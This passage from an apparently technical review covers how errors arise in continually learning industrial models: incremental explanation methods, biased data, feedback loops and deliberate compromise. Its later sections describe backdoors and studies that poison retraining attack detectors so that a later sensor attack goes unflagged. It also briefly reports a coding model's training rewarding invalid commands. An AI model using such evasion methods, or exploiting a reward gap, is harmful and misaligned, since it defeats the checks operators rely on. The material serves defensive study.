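The smoothing parameter α is the weight of the newest record. The scores add up to approximately the model's improvement over always giving its average output.

With 29 inputs and 10 filled-in values for each step, the program runs the model about 290 times per record. The interventional version keeps a single store of recent records, and each new record replaces a randomly chosen one. The observational version needs far more memory because it trains a decision tree for every input and keeps a separate store at each of the tree's end points. If each tree had 32 end points, 29 inputs would require 928 stores.

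Incremental permutation feature importance, or iPFI, is simpler. It replaces one input's value with a value from another recent record and keeps a running estimate of how much the model's error grows. Muschalik and colleagues ran both methods on a stream of Australian electricity market data and got similar rankings of the inputs. However, the iPFI scores do not add up to the model's improvement, so their sizes are harder to interpret.

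To test accuracy, the researchers switched at random between fixed models whose true scores they had calculated beforehand. When the model changed every 2,000 records on average, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.038. Recalculating the scores from a sliding window of 1,000 records gave an error of 0.420, even though it ran the model 20 times as often. The sliding window did worse because it gave records from before a change the same weight as newer ones.

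The test closest to industry used a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors, two of which developed faults. The model was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and tries to reconstruct them, and it updated after every reading. iSAGE divided the reconstruction error among the sensors, and the researchers could easily pick out the faulty sensor by inspecting the scores. They did not report how long this took or how often a healthy sensor would have looked faulty.

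iSAGE suits an autoencoder because the correct output is the reading itself. For a soft sensor, the correct value comes from the laboratory, often after several model updates. By then, iSAGE can only score the current model on the old record, unless the plant stored the earlier version.

Smoothing adds a further delay. The water test used α = 0.001. After a sudden change, the estimate covers half the distance to its new value after n records, where

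$$0.999^n = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx 693$$

With α at 0.001, the scores take about 690 records to move half-way to their new values. That is under 12 hours if a reading arrives every minute, but almost a year for a soft sensor with two laboratory results a day. Moving 90 per cent of the way takes about 2,300 records. Raising α to 0.01 cuts the half-way time to 69 records but makes the random variation in the scores about three times as large.

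During the delay, the estimate may not describe any version of the model that ever existed. If the contributions in the two-sensor example jump from 6 and 3 to 3 and 6, a running average with α = 0.001 gives 4.5 and 4.5 after 693 records. An investigator would conclude that the model relied equally on both sensors, although neither version did. Muschalik and colleagues prove that iSAGE converges to the right scores only if the model and the process stay the same.

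### Running effect curves

An importance score does not show whether a higher reading raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence curve does. To draw one for a temperature, a program sets the temperature to a series of values, leaves the other inputs as they were in real records, and averages the model's outputs at each value. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iPDP*, turn this into a running estimate. If v is one of the chosen temperatures and r stands for the other inputs in the newest record, the height g of the curve at v changes by the rule

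$$g_t(v) = (1-\alpha)\,g_{t-1}(v) + \alpha\,f_t(v, r)$$

The method needs no true answers, so late laboratory results do not delay it. It stores the curve and some recent values of the input, and uses those values to shift the curve's range when the plant moves to new conditions. With 10 points per curve and 29 inputs, it too runs the model 290 times per record. Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that detailed curves for every input may require too much computation in some applications.

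In one synthetic test, the researchers reversed the effect of an input after 20,000 records, and the curve changed from rising to falling. The iPFI score could show that something had changed, but not that the effect had reversed. On the electricity data, the curve for the price in the state of Victoria was flat for about 22,000 records, then U-shaped, and later closer to a straight line.

The method also smooths these curves by averaging the positions of the points as well as their heights, which is accurate only where the curve is nearly straight. Suppose the model's output is the square of an input, and the range shifts so that one point moves from 0 to 2. Halfway through, the method places the point at 1 and gives it a height of 2, the average of 0 and 4, although the model's real output at 1 is 1. Partial dependence can also hide an effect that depends on another input. If a higher temperature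 raises the output at high pressure and lowers it equally at low pressure, the average curve may be flat.

### Detecting outdated explanations

Haug and Zürn's method, CDLEEDS, detects when an explanation of an individual output has become outdated, without calculating any contributions. Because the contributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, it tracks this difference instead. It groups similar records, keeps up to 200 recent differences for each group, and uses a statistical test to compare the average of the older half with that of the newer half. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm for that group. Memory use grows with the number of groups times the number of values kept for each.

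In experiments on four data streams, the researchers recalculated the explanations of 100 records only when CDLEEDS raised an alarm or moved a record to another group. This avoided 56 to 96 per cent of the recalculations, and the contributions stayed close to those obtained by recalculating every time.

CDLEEDS was less impressive as a general drift detector. Haug and Zürn scored each detector by averaging the share of known changes it found and the share of its alarms that were correct. CDLEEDS had the best average score of the seven methods, 0.58 out of 1, but two others scored 0.56. The first correct alarm from CDLEEDS came between 152 and 13,251 records after a change. For a plant that stores half-hour averages, the longer delay would be about nine months.

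CDLEEDS would not detect the change from 2a + b to a + 2b, because the output minus the baseline output is 9 both before and after. Averaging over similar records would not help if a and b have the same average within the group. The test in CDLEEDS also assumes that records are independent, but successive readings from a plant usually are not, which can lead to false alarms.

A slow sensor drift can also go undetected because CDLEEDS takes its baseline from a moving average of past records, which follows the sensor as the tank monitor's 30-night mean does. With the setting used in the experiments and a fixed straight-line model, the average eventually trails the drifting sensor by a constant 999 times the drift per record. The contributions relative to this baseline then stop changing, so the alarms stop. This is correct by the method's own definition, but the sensor is still drifting.

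### Explaining a change in the data

*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) explains the change in the data, whereas the methods so far explain the model. It trains a second model to estimate from a record's values when the plant recorded it. If the data have not changed over time, the values contain no information about the date and the second model can only guess. If it can date the records, the inputs it uses are the ones that changed, and ordinary feature attribution can identify them. An investigator needs only the plant's data historian to do this, even if every old checkpoint is gone.

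For the overfilled tank, the reported level falls by 1 mm a night while the metered volume stays the same. The level alone would therefore be enough to tell which night a record came from, so the explanation would single out the level reading, although the tank monitor never raised an alarm.

Hinder and colleagues tested the approach by altering between one and five inputs in streams of 1,000 records. They scored how well it ranked the altered inputs above the others, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) as the dating model, the score was 1.00 when they added a large constant to one input. It fell to 0.84 when they shuffled the input's values among the records, which keeps the same set of values and changes only their relation to the other inputs. When they shuffled five inputs and used a neural network instead,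 the score was 0.51, no better than guessing.

A fault in one place can also change the relationships among many inputs. In a further test on networks of connected variables, the researchers altered a few variables directly and counted every variable connected to them as changed. The methods had trouble identifying those further from the altered ones. This weakness could help an investigator, since the inputs nearest the source of the change are more useful to find.

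The researchers also simulated two sensor faults in a water network, where changing demand also affected the readings. The approach identified the faulty sensors after some delay, but a list of sensors doesn't show what happened to them. Hinder and colleagues illustrate this with zoo pictures in which an explanation highlights a fox but doesn't show whether the foxes changed colour or disappeared.

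Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, explain a change in the data by showing pairs of records from before and after it. Their method finds records that are common in one period and rare in the other, then matches each with a similar record from the other period. In a plant, a pair might be two batches with nearly the same temperatures and pressures but a much lower flow reading in the later one. An engineer can then see which reading changed and in which direction.

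The calculation time grows with the square of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about a hundred times as long. This version also needs a definite date for the change, and there isn't one when a gauge drifts by 1 mm a day. The later work by Hinder and colleagues can handle gradual change by grouping records according to how their frequency varies over time.

### Comparing two versions of a model

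If investigators have checkpoints from before and after an update, they can compare the models directly. This is easy for a linear model. When the model changes from 2a + b to a + 2b, the coefficient of a falls by 1 and the coefficient of b rises by 1. Since both readings are 3, the contribution of a falls by 3 and the contribution of b rises by 3.

In a neural network, the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a network calculates 2a in one internal unit and b in another, then adds the results. If the two units swap places, their parameters change but the output stays the same for every input. A small parameter change can also have a large effect. If a model's input is a pressure of 100,000 pascals, raising the coefficient on pressure by 0.001 adds 100 to the output.

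Haug and Zürn's comparison includes ERICS, a method that detects drift from changes in the distributions of a model's parameters. ERICS scored 0.55 on average across the eight streams it could handle. It raised its first correct alarm within 100 records on seven of them but took 75,032 records on the eighth. The short delays are weak evidence on their own, because a detector that constantly raises alarms would also have them.

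Investigators can learn more by running both checkpoints on the same records and calculating contributions with the same baseline and method. In the two-sensor example, this shows that 3 units of contribution moved from a to b, although the output stayed the same. Programs that sample random orders give slightly different contributions each time, so repeating the calculation helps show whether a difference is larger than this variation. The comparison shows how the update changed the model's behaviour. Identifying the training examples that caused the change requires data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to an output.

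### Explanations as evidence of cause

Suppose an attribution shows that a wrong estimate came mainly from one thermometer, which read 10 degrees too high. As with the tank gauge, deposits or an intruder could have caused the same readings, and the attribution would be the same in both cases. A better attribution method would not distinguish the two causes, because it would use the same readings. Hinder and colleagues mention attacks, leaks and other failures as possible causes of drift, but their method identifies the affected inputs, not the cause.

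The electricity data used in several of these tests show how easily an investigator could misread an explanation. Hinder and Hammer trace a well-known change in the data to May 1997, when a new national market opened and the dataset gained three columns, including the price in Victoria. Whoever prepared the dataset filled the earlier rows of these columns with constant values. Muschalik and colleagues' methods correctly show that the models later began to rely on the Victorian price. But the change was partly one of record-keeping, and nobody could have learned that from the importance scores or the curves.

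An explanation can still narrow the search. If it reduces 29 suspect sensors to one, engineers can check that sensor's calibration, wiring and access records first. This helps, especially where a check means stopping the process, but only if the explanation points to the right sensor.

When a continually learning system makes an error, an explanation that divides the model's output among its inputs may point to the wrong sensor. Suppose sensor a gives bad readings for several weeks, and training on those readings changes the model from 2a + b to a + 2b. Engineers then repair sensor a. If the new weights produce an error the next day, the explanation assigns most of the output to sensor b, which has never been faulty. The bad readings from a caused the error by changing the model, so investigators would have to look at earlier updates to find the cause.

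These experiments measure how well a program ranks inputs, approximates known scores or detects changes, not whether explanations help operators find faults faster. Even Hinder and Hammer's test of "explainability" measures how often the program misidentified parts of an artificial dataset. Muschalik and colleagues write in the iSAGE paper that researchers still need to rigorously evaluate how people interact with continuously updated explanations. A useful trial would give operators the same alarms with and without explanations, include some explanations that wrongly point to a working sensor, and record the time to a diagnosis and the number of unnecessary repairs.

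## How biased data produce errors

Investigators may trace an error to one sensor or one update and still not know what was wrong with the data. Even data that nobody has tampered with can cause a model to make errors. Biased data systematically misrepresent a process because of what the plant sampled, how it took measurements or how people labelled the results.

### Statistical bias and unfair treatment

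In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average error:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E stands for the average over many repetitions. If a gauge's readings scatter evenly around the true level, the errors mostly cancel out in the average of 100 readings. If the gauge always reads 5 mm low, the average is also 5 mm low, and collecting more readings doesn't correct this.

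In ordinary speech, bias often means unfair treatment of people, which is different from a systematic error such as a gauge reading low. A model can accurately predict supervisors' past ratings of workers and still be unfair, if those ratings were unfair. Systems that assess or assist workers can be biased in both senses. Suppose two shifts each make 2 per cent defective parts, but inspectors check half of the night shift's output and only a tenth of the day shift's. They would record defects in 1 per cent of the night output and 0.2 per cent of the day output, so a model trained on these counts would rate the night shift five times as bad. A camera system meant to help workers could also harm them if engineers trained it in daylight, because it might raise more false alarms at night and make the night shift look slow.

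Decisions based on such a model can make the difference last. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose decisions raise or lower the probability of a positive outcome by 20 per cent. The model was unbiased at first, but after repeated retraining on those outcomes it overestimated one group's interests by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by about the same amount. The simulation concerned users of an online platform, but a plant that gave the best training to the workers its model rated highest could get a similar result.

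### Conditions missing from the data

Training reduces the average error over the recorded examples, so a condition with no examples has no influence on the parameters. The model's output there depends on the form of its formula. Kernel regression, for instance, estimates a reading as a weighted average of stored readings:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight w is larger for stored records that resemble the current one. If all the stored levels are between 50 and 60 per cent, the estimate can't fall below 50, even if the true level is 40.

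Researchers from the University of Tennessee tested models of this kind on nuclear plant data for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, published in 2008. They trained the models on data from high-power operation and then applied them to data that included lower power. The models' estimates became much less accurate, and their ability to detect sensor drift worsened.

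Detectors that inspect product images can also perform worse when the background changes. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a test in which changing only the backgrounds in a standard image set lowered detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. Comparisons between different image sets can show larger drops. *SPARC* (2026) cites a detector that scored 99.1 per cent on one set and 71.0 per cent on another with new backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, but warns that such sets also differ in their products and defects.

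Failures are rare in industrial data because plants work hard to avoid them. In *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, Siemens' case study of its own factory in Rastatt, optical inspection machines flagged 40 per cent of circuit boards. Of these alarms, 97.5 per cent were false, so only 1 per cent of all boards had a fault that the machines had caught. A model that dismissed every alarm would be right 97.5 per cent of the time but would let all of those faults through.

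### Sensors that misread

Many nuclear plants measure the flow of feedwater with a venturi meter, a narrowed section of pipe in which the pressure drops as the water speeds up. Corrosion products build up in the narrow part and increase the pressure drop, so the meter reads too high. Operators calculate the reactor's power from this flow, so they overestimate the power and have to run the reactor below its licensed limit. *Regularization of Feedwater Flow Rate Evaluation for Venturi Meter Fouling Problem* (Gribok, Attieh and colleagues) cites average losses of 1 to 2 per cent of full power and puts the cost of a 2 per cent loss in an 800-megawatt unit at about $20,000 a day.

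A model trained on readings from a fouled meter learns the meter's error. If the meter reads 2 per cent high and the model reproduces its readings perfectly, the training error is zero, but every estimate is 2 per cent too high. To avoid this, Gribok and colleagues trained a model of the Crystal River plant only on data from the start-up and first days after cleaning. The model estimated the flow from 24 other measurements, and the gap between its estimates and the meter's later readings showed how far the meter had drifted.

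Deposits can return within a month, so the period of clean data is short, and the results depended heavily on how much of it the researchers used. A model trained on about eight days of data estimated the meter's error about six months later at 9,820 pounds an hour, while one trained on about two weeks of data estimated it at 42,860. The researchers recommend regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its training data. Continual learning that used the fouled meter's readings as the true answers would be worse, because the model would follow the meter and the gap between its predictions and the readings would shrink.

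### Inconsistent labels

People also make systematic errors when they label products. In surface inspection, a defect and its background are often the same material. *Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set* (2023) describes the boundary between them as a region rather than a line. Different people draw this boundary in different places, and models trained on their labels report false defects and miss real ones.

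Random labelling mistakes may do little harm if there are enough examples. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), adding 5 per cent random label noise in training lowered a detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by only 0.006. Consistent differences between labellers are more serious. Suppose one inspector rejects scratches longer than 3 mm and another rejects only those longer than 5 mm. The limit the model learns depends on who labelled more examples, so if the stricter inspector leaves, later updates will make the model more lenient.

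According to Siemens, the many false alarms made the Rastatt operators more likely to approve faulty boards. Siemens builds its model partly from operators' classifications, so the model could learn this consistent leniency. The company says the model is consistently more accurate than the operators, but showing this requires evidence other than their labels, such as later tests of the boards.

Sometimes labels conflict because the data omit what the inspector knew. In the aerospace inspections studied in *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021), the permitted size of a defect depends on its type. Two defects with the same depth and width can therefore correctly have different labels, one repairable and the other not. A model that receives only depth and width can't learn to tell such defects apart.

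Clearer criteria may solve much of this. In a project in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, inspectors' ratings of circuit boards matched the reference answers 73 per cent of the time before the criteria were rewritten and 99 per cent afterwards. This is only an illustration, since the figures don't come from a documented plant.

### Definitions that change

Correct labels can also become wrong when the quality standard changes. Suppose a plant rejects scratches longer than 5 mm and a customer then asks for a limit of 3 mm. Every old image of a 4 mm scratch still has the label "good". If the training set contains 24 months of old labels and one month of new ones, and production has been steady, 96 per cent of its 4 mm scratches have the wrong label. A drift alarm that monitors only the images would not go off, because the scratches haven't changed.

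Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, proposes comparing the two definitions directly. If Q is the rule that assigns a label to record z, the records to correct are those for which

$$Q_{\text{old}}(z) \neq Q_{\text{new}}(z)$$

In the scratch example, these are the scratches longer than 3 mm and up to 5 mm. In Lamaakal's tests, the method reprocessed 14.7 per cent of past records and took 179 seconds per update on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. The tests used financial, demographic, cybersecurity and graph data, but no factory data. The method also needs records of whatever the rule refers to. If a plant stored only images and verdicts, someone would have to measure the old scratches again.

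### Retraining on data without alarms

Continual learning can add bias of its own. Engineers don't want a detector to learn that faults are normal, so they may leave any data that raised an alarm out of its training. *Adaptive NAD* (2024), a detector for network traffic, similarly trains on records that it has classified with high confidence. But a rare, valid condition, such as a yearly cleaning cycle, may also raise an alarm. If the detector doesn't then train on data from that condition, it will raise the same alarm next year.

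The filter also makes ordinary variation look smaller. Suppose valid readings follow a bell curve and an alarm sounds for any reading more than two standard deviations from the mean. At first, 4.6 per cent of valid readings raise an alarm. If each update recalculates the standard deviation from many new readings that raised no alarm, the first update gives 0.88 of the true value. This tightens the alarm limits, so 7.9 per cent of valid readings then raise an alarm. Further updates tighten the limits until about one valid reading in seven raises an alarm, although the process has not changed.

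One remedy is to let people restore valid data. In *DAICS* (2020), a detector for industrial control systems, a technician who recognises a false alarm can trigger an update that adds the new condition. This works only if the technician can recognise false alarms and doesn't receive too many alarms to check. Correcting a missed anomaly is harder. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that learning from one means narrowing what counts as normal without causing more false alarms.

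*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) describes another approach, which is to suspend the detector when operating conditions change, retrain it on data from the new conditions and switch it back on. But if the change was a fault, the detector learns to treat it as normal. The researchers who worked for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission insist that engineers first confirm that new training data are free of faults, though they concede that fault-free data may not be readily available.

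### When a model determines what people inspect

Chip makers typically measure only a sample of their wafers and can use a model to estimate the rest, as *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes. Unlike a random sample, a sample that the model itself selects may not represent production fairly.

In a hypothetical plant, lines A and B each make 1,000 parts a week. On both lines, 5 per cent of the parts are defective, and inspectors find every defect in the parts they check. A model estimates each line's defect rate as the share of defective parts among all those checked from that line so far. The plant first checks 20 parts from each line. After that, it checks every part from a line with an estimate of at least 3 per cent and none from a line with a lower estimate.

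Suppose the first sample contains one defect from A and none from B. Inspection of A continues, and its estimate stays close to the correct 5 per cent. B's estimate is zero, so inspection stops and the estimate never changes. After ten weeks, B has shipped about 500 defective parts and the records contain no defects from it. The chance of such a start is substantial, because a sample of 20 parts from a line with 5 per cent defects contains none with probability

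$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the first sample from B had contained four defects, the estimated defect rate would have been 20 per cent, and continued inspection would have brought it down to about 5 per cent. The plant corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If it checked 20 random parts from B each week, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defect within three weeks.

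*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves more generally that when a model learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts, repeated retraining can end arbitrarily far from the solution that full data would give, even if the model's decisions have no effect on the outcomes. A routine test may not reveal the problem. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that new examples usually go at random into either the training or the test data. In the invented plant, nearly all the test parts would therefore come from line A, and the model would score well.

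*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes this kind of loop in a deployed system that recommends images to users. Pinterest trained a ranking model on what users clicked or saved, and the next months' data mostly covered images that this model had ranked highly. A new model trained on those data couldn't beat the old one. The engineers then showed randomly chosen images in a small share of requests and trained only on the responses to these. The resulting models did better, despite having much less data.

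*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a faster loop at the software company Cursor, which trains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. The training program used to discard examples in which the model sent an invalid command to another program. These failures therefore never lowered the model's reward, and training made the model more likely to send invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A plant that drops incomplete records before each update should check whether the missing values are related to the errors.

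At Rastatt, the model assesses a board before an operator would check it, and Siemens continually updates its models. If operators no longer check the boards that the model clears, the new labels will come only from boards it flags. Siemens doesn't explain which boards supply the data for its updates.

### Traces that bias leaves

If under-sampling caused the errors, they should be concentrated in the conditions with few examples. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports that one version of an inspection model scored 5.1, 6.7 and 0.2 points lower at separating good images from bad ones under three changes of lighting than under regular lighting. These differences are uncertain because they come from one training run and some groups had as few as four normal images. Even a clear concentration of errors is only moderate evidence of under-sampling, since a dim image may be hard to judge however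 many examples the model has had. The evidence is stronger if the errors decrease after engineers add examples from the affected condition.

Another trace is the same error appearing on machines with the same type of sensor. According to *Methods for Monitoring and Adjustment of Reactor Power Measurement Drift* (2007), a report by the electricity research institute EPRI, many American nuclear units overestimated their power between 1990 and 1996 because their venturi meters were fouled. If ten sensors drifted independently and were equally likely to drift up or down, all ten would drift the same way only about once in 500 cases. A shared error is therefore good evidence of a shared cause, but that cause could be the sensor's design, a calibration procedure or an intruder's interference with software the machines share.

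Agreement between sensors is limited evidence that they are right. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, readings from three level sensors at the same point had correlations of about 0.99. When the researchers added an artificial drift to one sensor, its correlation with the others fell to 0.64. They warn that smaller drifts might not show up. If all three sensors had fouled at the same rate, the correlations would have stayed high despite the errors.

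Bias may also begin soon after maintenance or a process change. Zong and colleagues use this connection in a system that reads shift logs and maintenance records and makes a limited correction to a soft sensor's output. It makes a smaller correction, or none, when the records are unclear. Timing alone is weak evidence of cause because plants carry out so much maintenance. If jobs occur at random, one every ten days on average, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one took place in the three days before any given error. A repeated pattern is more convincing, as when a venturi meter reads correctly after each cleaning and gradually drifts upwards again.

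### The fouled tank gauge

If deposits caused the drift in the tank example, the gauge's readings on day 200 have a bias of −200 mm. The monitor uses the mean of the previous 30 readings as normal, and that mean has a bias of −184.5 mm. The errors can't be concentrated in an under-sampled condition, because the plant fills the tank to the same level every night. It is also hard to find when the drift began, because the ordinary scatter of a real gauge would hide a change of 1 mm.

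Comparing the gauge with those in other tanks is more useful. If the readings of gauges of the same type in the same liquid also drift down by about 1 mm a day, a defect in one gauge is an unlikely cause, although deposits and a change in the liquid both remain possible. Correlating the readings with the metered volume would not help, because the volume is the same every night and a constant has no correlation with anything. Engineers would instead have to calculate the level that the metered volume should produce and subtract the gauge's reading from it.

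Leaving out readings that trigger an alarm wouldn't protect the monitor from this drift, because no reading triggers one. After a sudden drop of 25 mm, leaving them out would keep the mean at its old value, and the alarm would sound every night until someone checked the gauge. The alarm would also sound every night if the plant had deliberately lowered the filling level by 25 mm.

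## How a compromise produces errors

A model can also learn from data that somebody has falsified. Falsifying data is one form of compromise, meaning deliberate, unauthorised interference with a system's data, model, software or sensors. Whether a compromise changes the model largely determines what investigators can find afterwards.

### What an intruder can alter

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on machine learning into three kinds. Evasion alters the inputs of a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. A model attack tampers with the model's parameters or structure directly. Poisoning alters the training data. An industrial system has other weak points, such as stored notes or examples, and the software that supplies the model's inputs and acts on its output.

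| What the intruder alters | Does the model change? | What investigators may find |
|---|---|---|
| Live inputs | No, unless later training uses them | The same inputs give the same wrong output |
| Training data | Yes, at the next update | An update that ran normally on false records |
| Labels | Yes, at the next update | Correct measurements paired with wrong answers |
| Stored notes or examples | No, though its outputs may | Unchanged parameters and an altered store |
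| Model file | Yes, at once | Parameters that no recorded update produced |
| Surrounding software | No | A model whose output differs from what the system recorded or did |

Suppose the tank gauge suddenly reads 25 mm too low. The monitor's limit is 20 mm, so it should raise an alarm. An intruder could silence it by lowering the stored mean by 25 mm or by raising the limit to 30 mm. In both cases, an investigator who recalculates that night from the historian's readings gets an alarm that the monitor never raised. If the stored mean differs from the recalculated one, somebody or something has changed the model's only parameter. If the means agree, the investigator should look at the limit and the software around it.

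If the intruder instead makes the gauge's reading fall by 1 mm a night, the recalculation agrees with the monitor, and only the readings are false.

With continual learning, an evasion attack can also become a poisoning attack. A false reading sent to a fixed model affects one output. If the plant stores that reading and trains the model on it, later outputs are wrong too, even after the false readings stop. For example, the model described earlier moves its one parameter halfway to each new value. If the true value is 10 and one false reading of 20 arrives, the parameter jumps from 10 to 15. After five correct readings it has fallen to 10.16, and the current model contains almost no evidence of the error.

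### Poisoning and backdoors

Zhao and colleagues distinguish untargeted poisoning attacks, which make a model worse in general, from targeted ones, which cause errors only in chosen cases. They treat backdoors separately. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an inspection model with a backdoor might correctly reject cracked castings but pass any that have a certain mark in one corner. Ordinary test images don't contain the mark, so the model's test score would not reveal the backdoor.

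Deep networks are vulnerable to poisoning partly because they have so many parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues, a network can memorise a few poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse on the rest.

Some attacks change only the labels of the training data, some only the inputs, and some both. Inspectors who audit the data by relabeling a sample of old images would probably find changed labels, but they could easily miss altered images whose labels are still right.

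### How poisoning could blind an attack detector

For a plant, the most worrying use of poisoning may be to hide a later attack. Two related studies tested this on attack detectors that retrain on plant data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) concluded that such detectors are hard to poison, but *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported successful poisoning in most of its tests.

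The detectors in both studies were autoencoders, like the one in the water-network test described earlier. At each moment k, the 2021 detector takes the largest gap between an actual reading y and its reconstruction ŷ, across all sensors j:

$$r_k = \max_j \left|\hat{y}_{k,j} - y_{k,j}\right|$$

It raises an alarm only if this gap exceeds a threshold at every moment in a short window. With a threshold of 0.2, successive gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 cause no alarm. The rule prevents false alarms from brief spikes.

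Poisoning changes what the detector predicts. Suppose an intruder plans to report a tank level of 0.9 when the detector would predict 0.3. The gap of 0.6 would trigger the alarm. If retraining on false data has raised the prediction to 0.75, the gap is only 0.15 and the same false report doesn't trigger the alarm.

The intruder's poisoned data must escape detection, because the studies assume that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The intruder must also keep the retrained detector from raising repeated false alarms on ordinary data, which would make operators suspicious.

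Both studies assume an intruder who controls sensor readings but cannot get into the network behind the controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false values. The intruder also knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and when it retrains. This is a worst case, so a defence that holds against such an intruder is reassuring, but a successful attack doesn't mean that a less informed intruder could repeat it.

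### The first tests on water-treatment data

The industrial data came from SWaT, a small-scale water-treatment plant built for research at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset has 51 sensor readings and machine states for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. In one type of attack, a level sensor falsely shows that a tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

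Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. They usually gave the detector only the attacked sensor's readings and one related signal, such as the flow into the same tank. They scaled the readings so that each sensor's normal range ran from 0 to 1.

Many of the attacks went far outside that range. In one, the false level reached 1.814. Tests on artificial signals had indicated that poisoning could not hide attacks this large, so the researchers tried reduced versions. They succeeded with four of the ten. One of these four needed no poisoning, because the detector already missed the reduced attack.

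Adding two more related signals to the model blocked three of the four successes, and halving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 blocked the other. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the model is hard to manipulate because the sensors are physically related and the model has few parameters. For example, if the flow meter shows water entering a tank, a model that has learned how flow and level relate is likely to flag a falling level.

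### Success with one falsified sensor

The 2021 study used seven of the same attacks, all on level sensors. Kravchik and colleagues falsified one sensor's readings at a time and also gave the detector two or three related signals. They tried two algorithms for finding effective poisoning data, one simpler than the other, and retrained the detector after each new false sample.

They also varied the sequence length, which is the number of successive readings the detector reconstructs together. The table gives the number of false samples needed to hide each attack for sequence lengths of 2 and 30. The threshold was 0.1 for attacks 3, 16 and 31, and 0.2 for the others.

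| SWaT attack | False level reading | Intended result | Simpler search (2 / 30) | More elaborate search (2 / 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises 1 mm a second | Tank runs dry | 1 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| 7 | Jumps above the danger level | Tank runs dry | 1 / 15 | 1 / 11 |
| 16 | Falls 1 mm a second | Tank overflows | 3 / failed | 1 / failed |
| 31 | Jumps below the low limit | Tank overflows | 11 / 39 | failed / failed |
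| 32 | Jumps above the danger level | Tank runs dry | 1 / 5 | 1 / 10 |
| 33 | Jumps above the high limit | Tank runs dry | 2 / 19 | 1 / failed |
| 36 | Jumps below the danger level | Tank overflows | 1 / 32 | 1 / 9 |

When sequences of 10 and 20 readings are included, the simpler search succeeded in 25 of 28 tests and the more elaborate one in 20. Every attack succeeded in at least one test. Attack 16 failed with both searches whenever the sequences had 10 or more readings, but only because the researchers had lowered the threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, it succeeded with one or two false samples at every sequence length.

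A failure here means the search found nothing within 300 rounds. On artificial signals, the researchers found that with unlimited time they could get the detector to accept almost any attack that its final layer could represent. The failed cases might therefore have succeeded with more rounds.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 2021 paper doesn't discuss the earlier result, so the explanation has to come from comparing the designs. The closest comparison is on attacks 33 and 36, where both studies modelled the same level sensor with the same flow meter, valve and pump, and used sequences of two readings and a threshold of 0.2 on scales of the same width. In 2020 the researchers found no poison that worked, even for a reduced attack, but in 2021 they needed only one or two false samples. The number of signals, the threshold and the sequence length therefore can't explain the difference.

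The two studies also used different attack data. Kravchik and Shabtai started from SWaT's recordings of the attacks, which contain the false readings but not the true levels. Kravchik and colleagues simulated attacks by altering attack-free data, so they knew the true values. Knowing these values probably made it easier to find false readings that the detector would accept.

The retraining also differed. In 2020 the researchers added the false data to the existing training set, which was ten times as long as the attack. In 2021 the researchers started from a trained model and retrained it on the false data and only the last part of the old data, which may have given the false samples more influence. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately. Still, the later results cast doubt on whether detectors that model physical processes generally resist poisoning, and on whether a few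 extra sensors are enough to protect them.

### Defences and their cost

Lower thresholds help because the intruder has to move the model in smaller steps and bring it closer to the planned attack. For attack 7, the intruder needed more false samples as the threshold was lowered, and below a certain point the attack failed. A low threshold can cause false alarms, but on the SWaT data Kravchik and colleagues could lower it to 0.05 without any.

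Longer sequences usually made poisoning slower too, but had little effect on ordinary detection. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.846 for single readings and 0.824 for sequences of 40.

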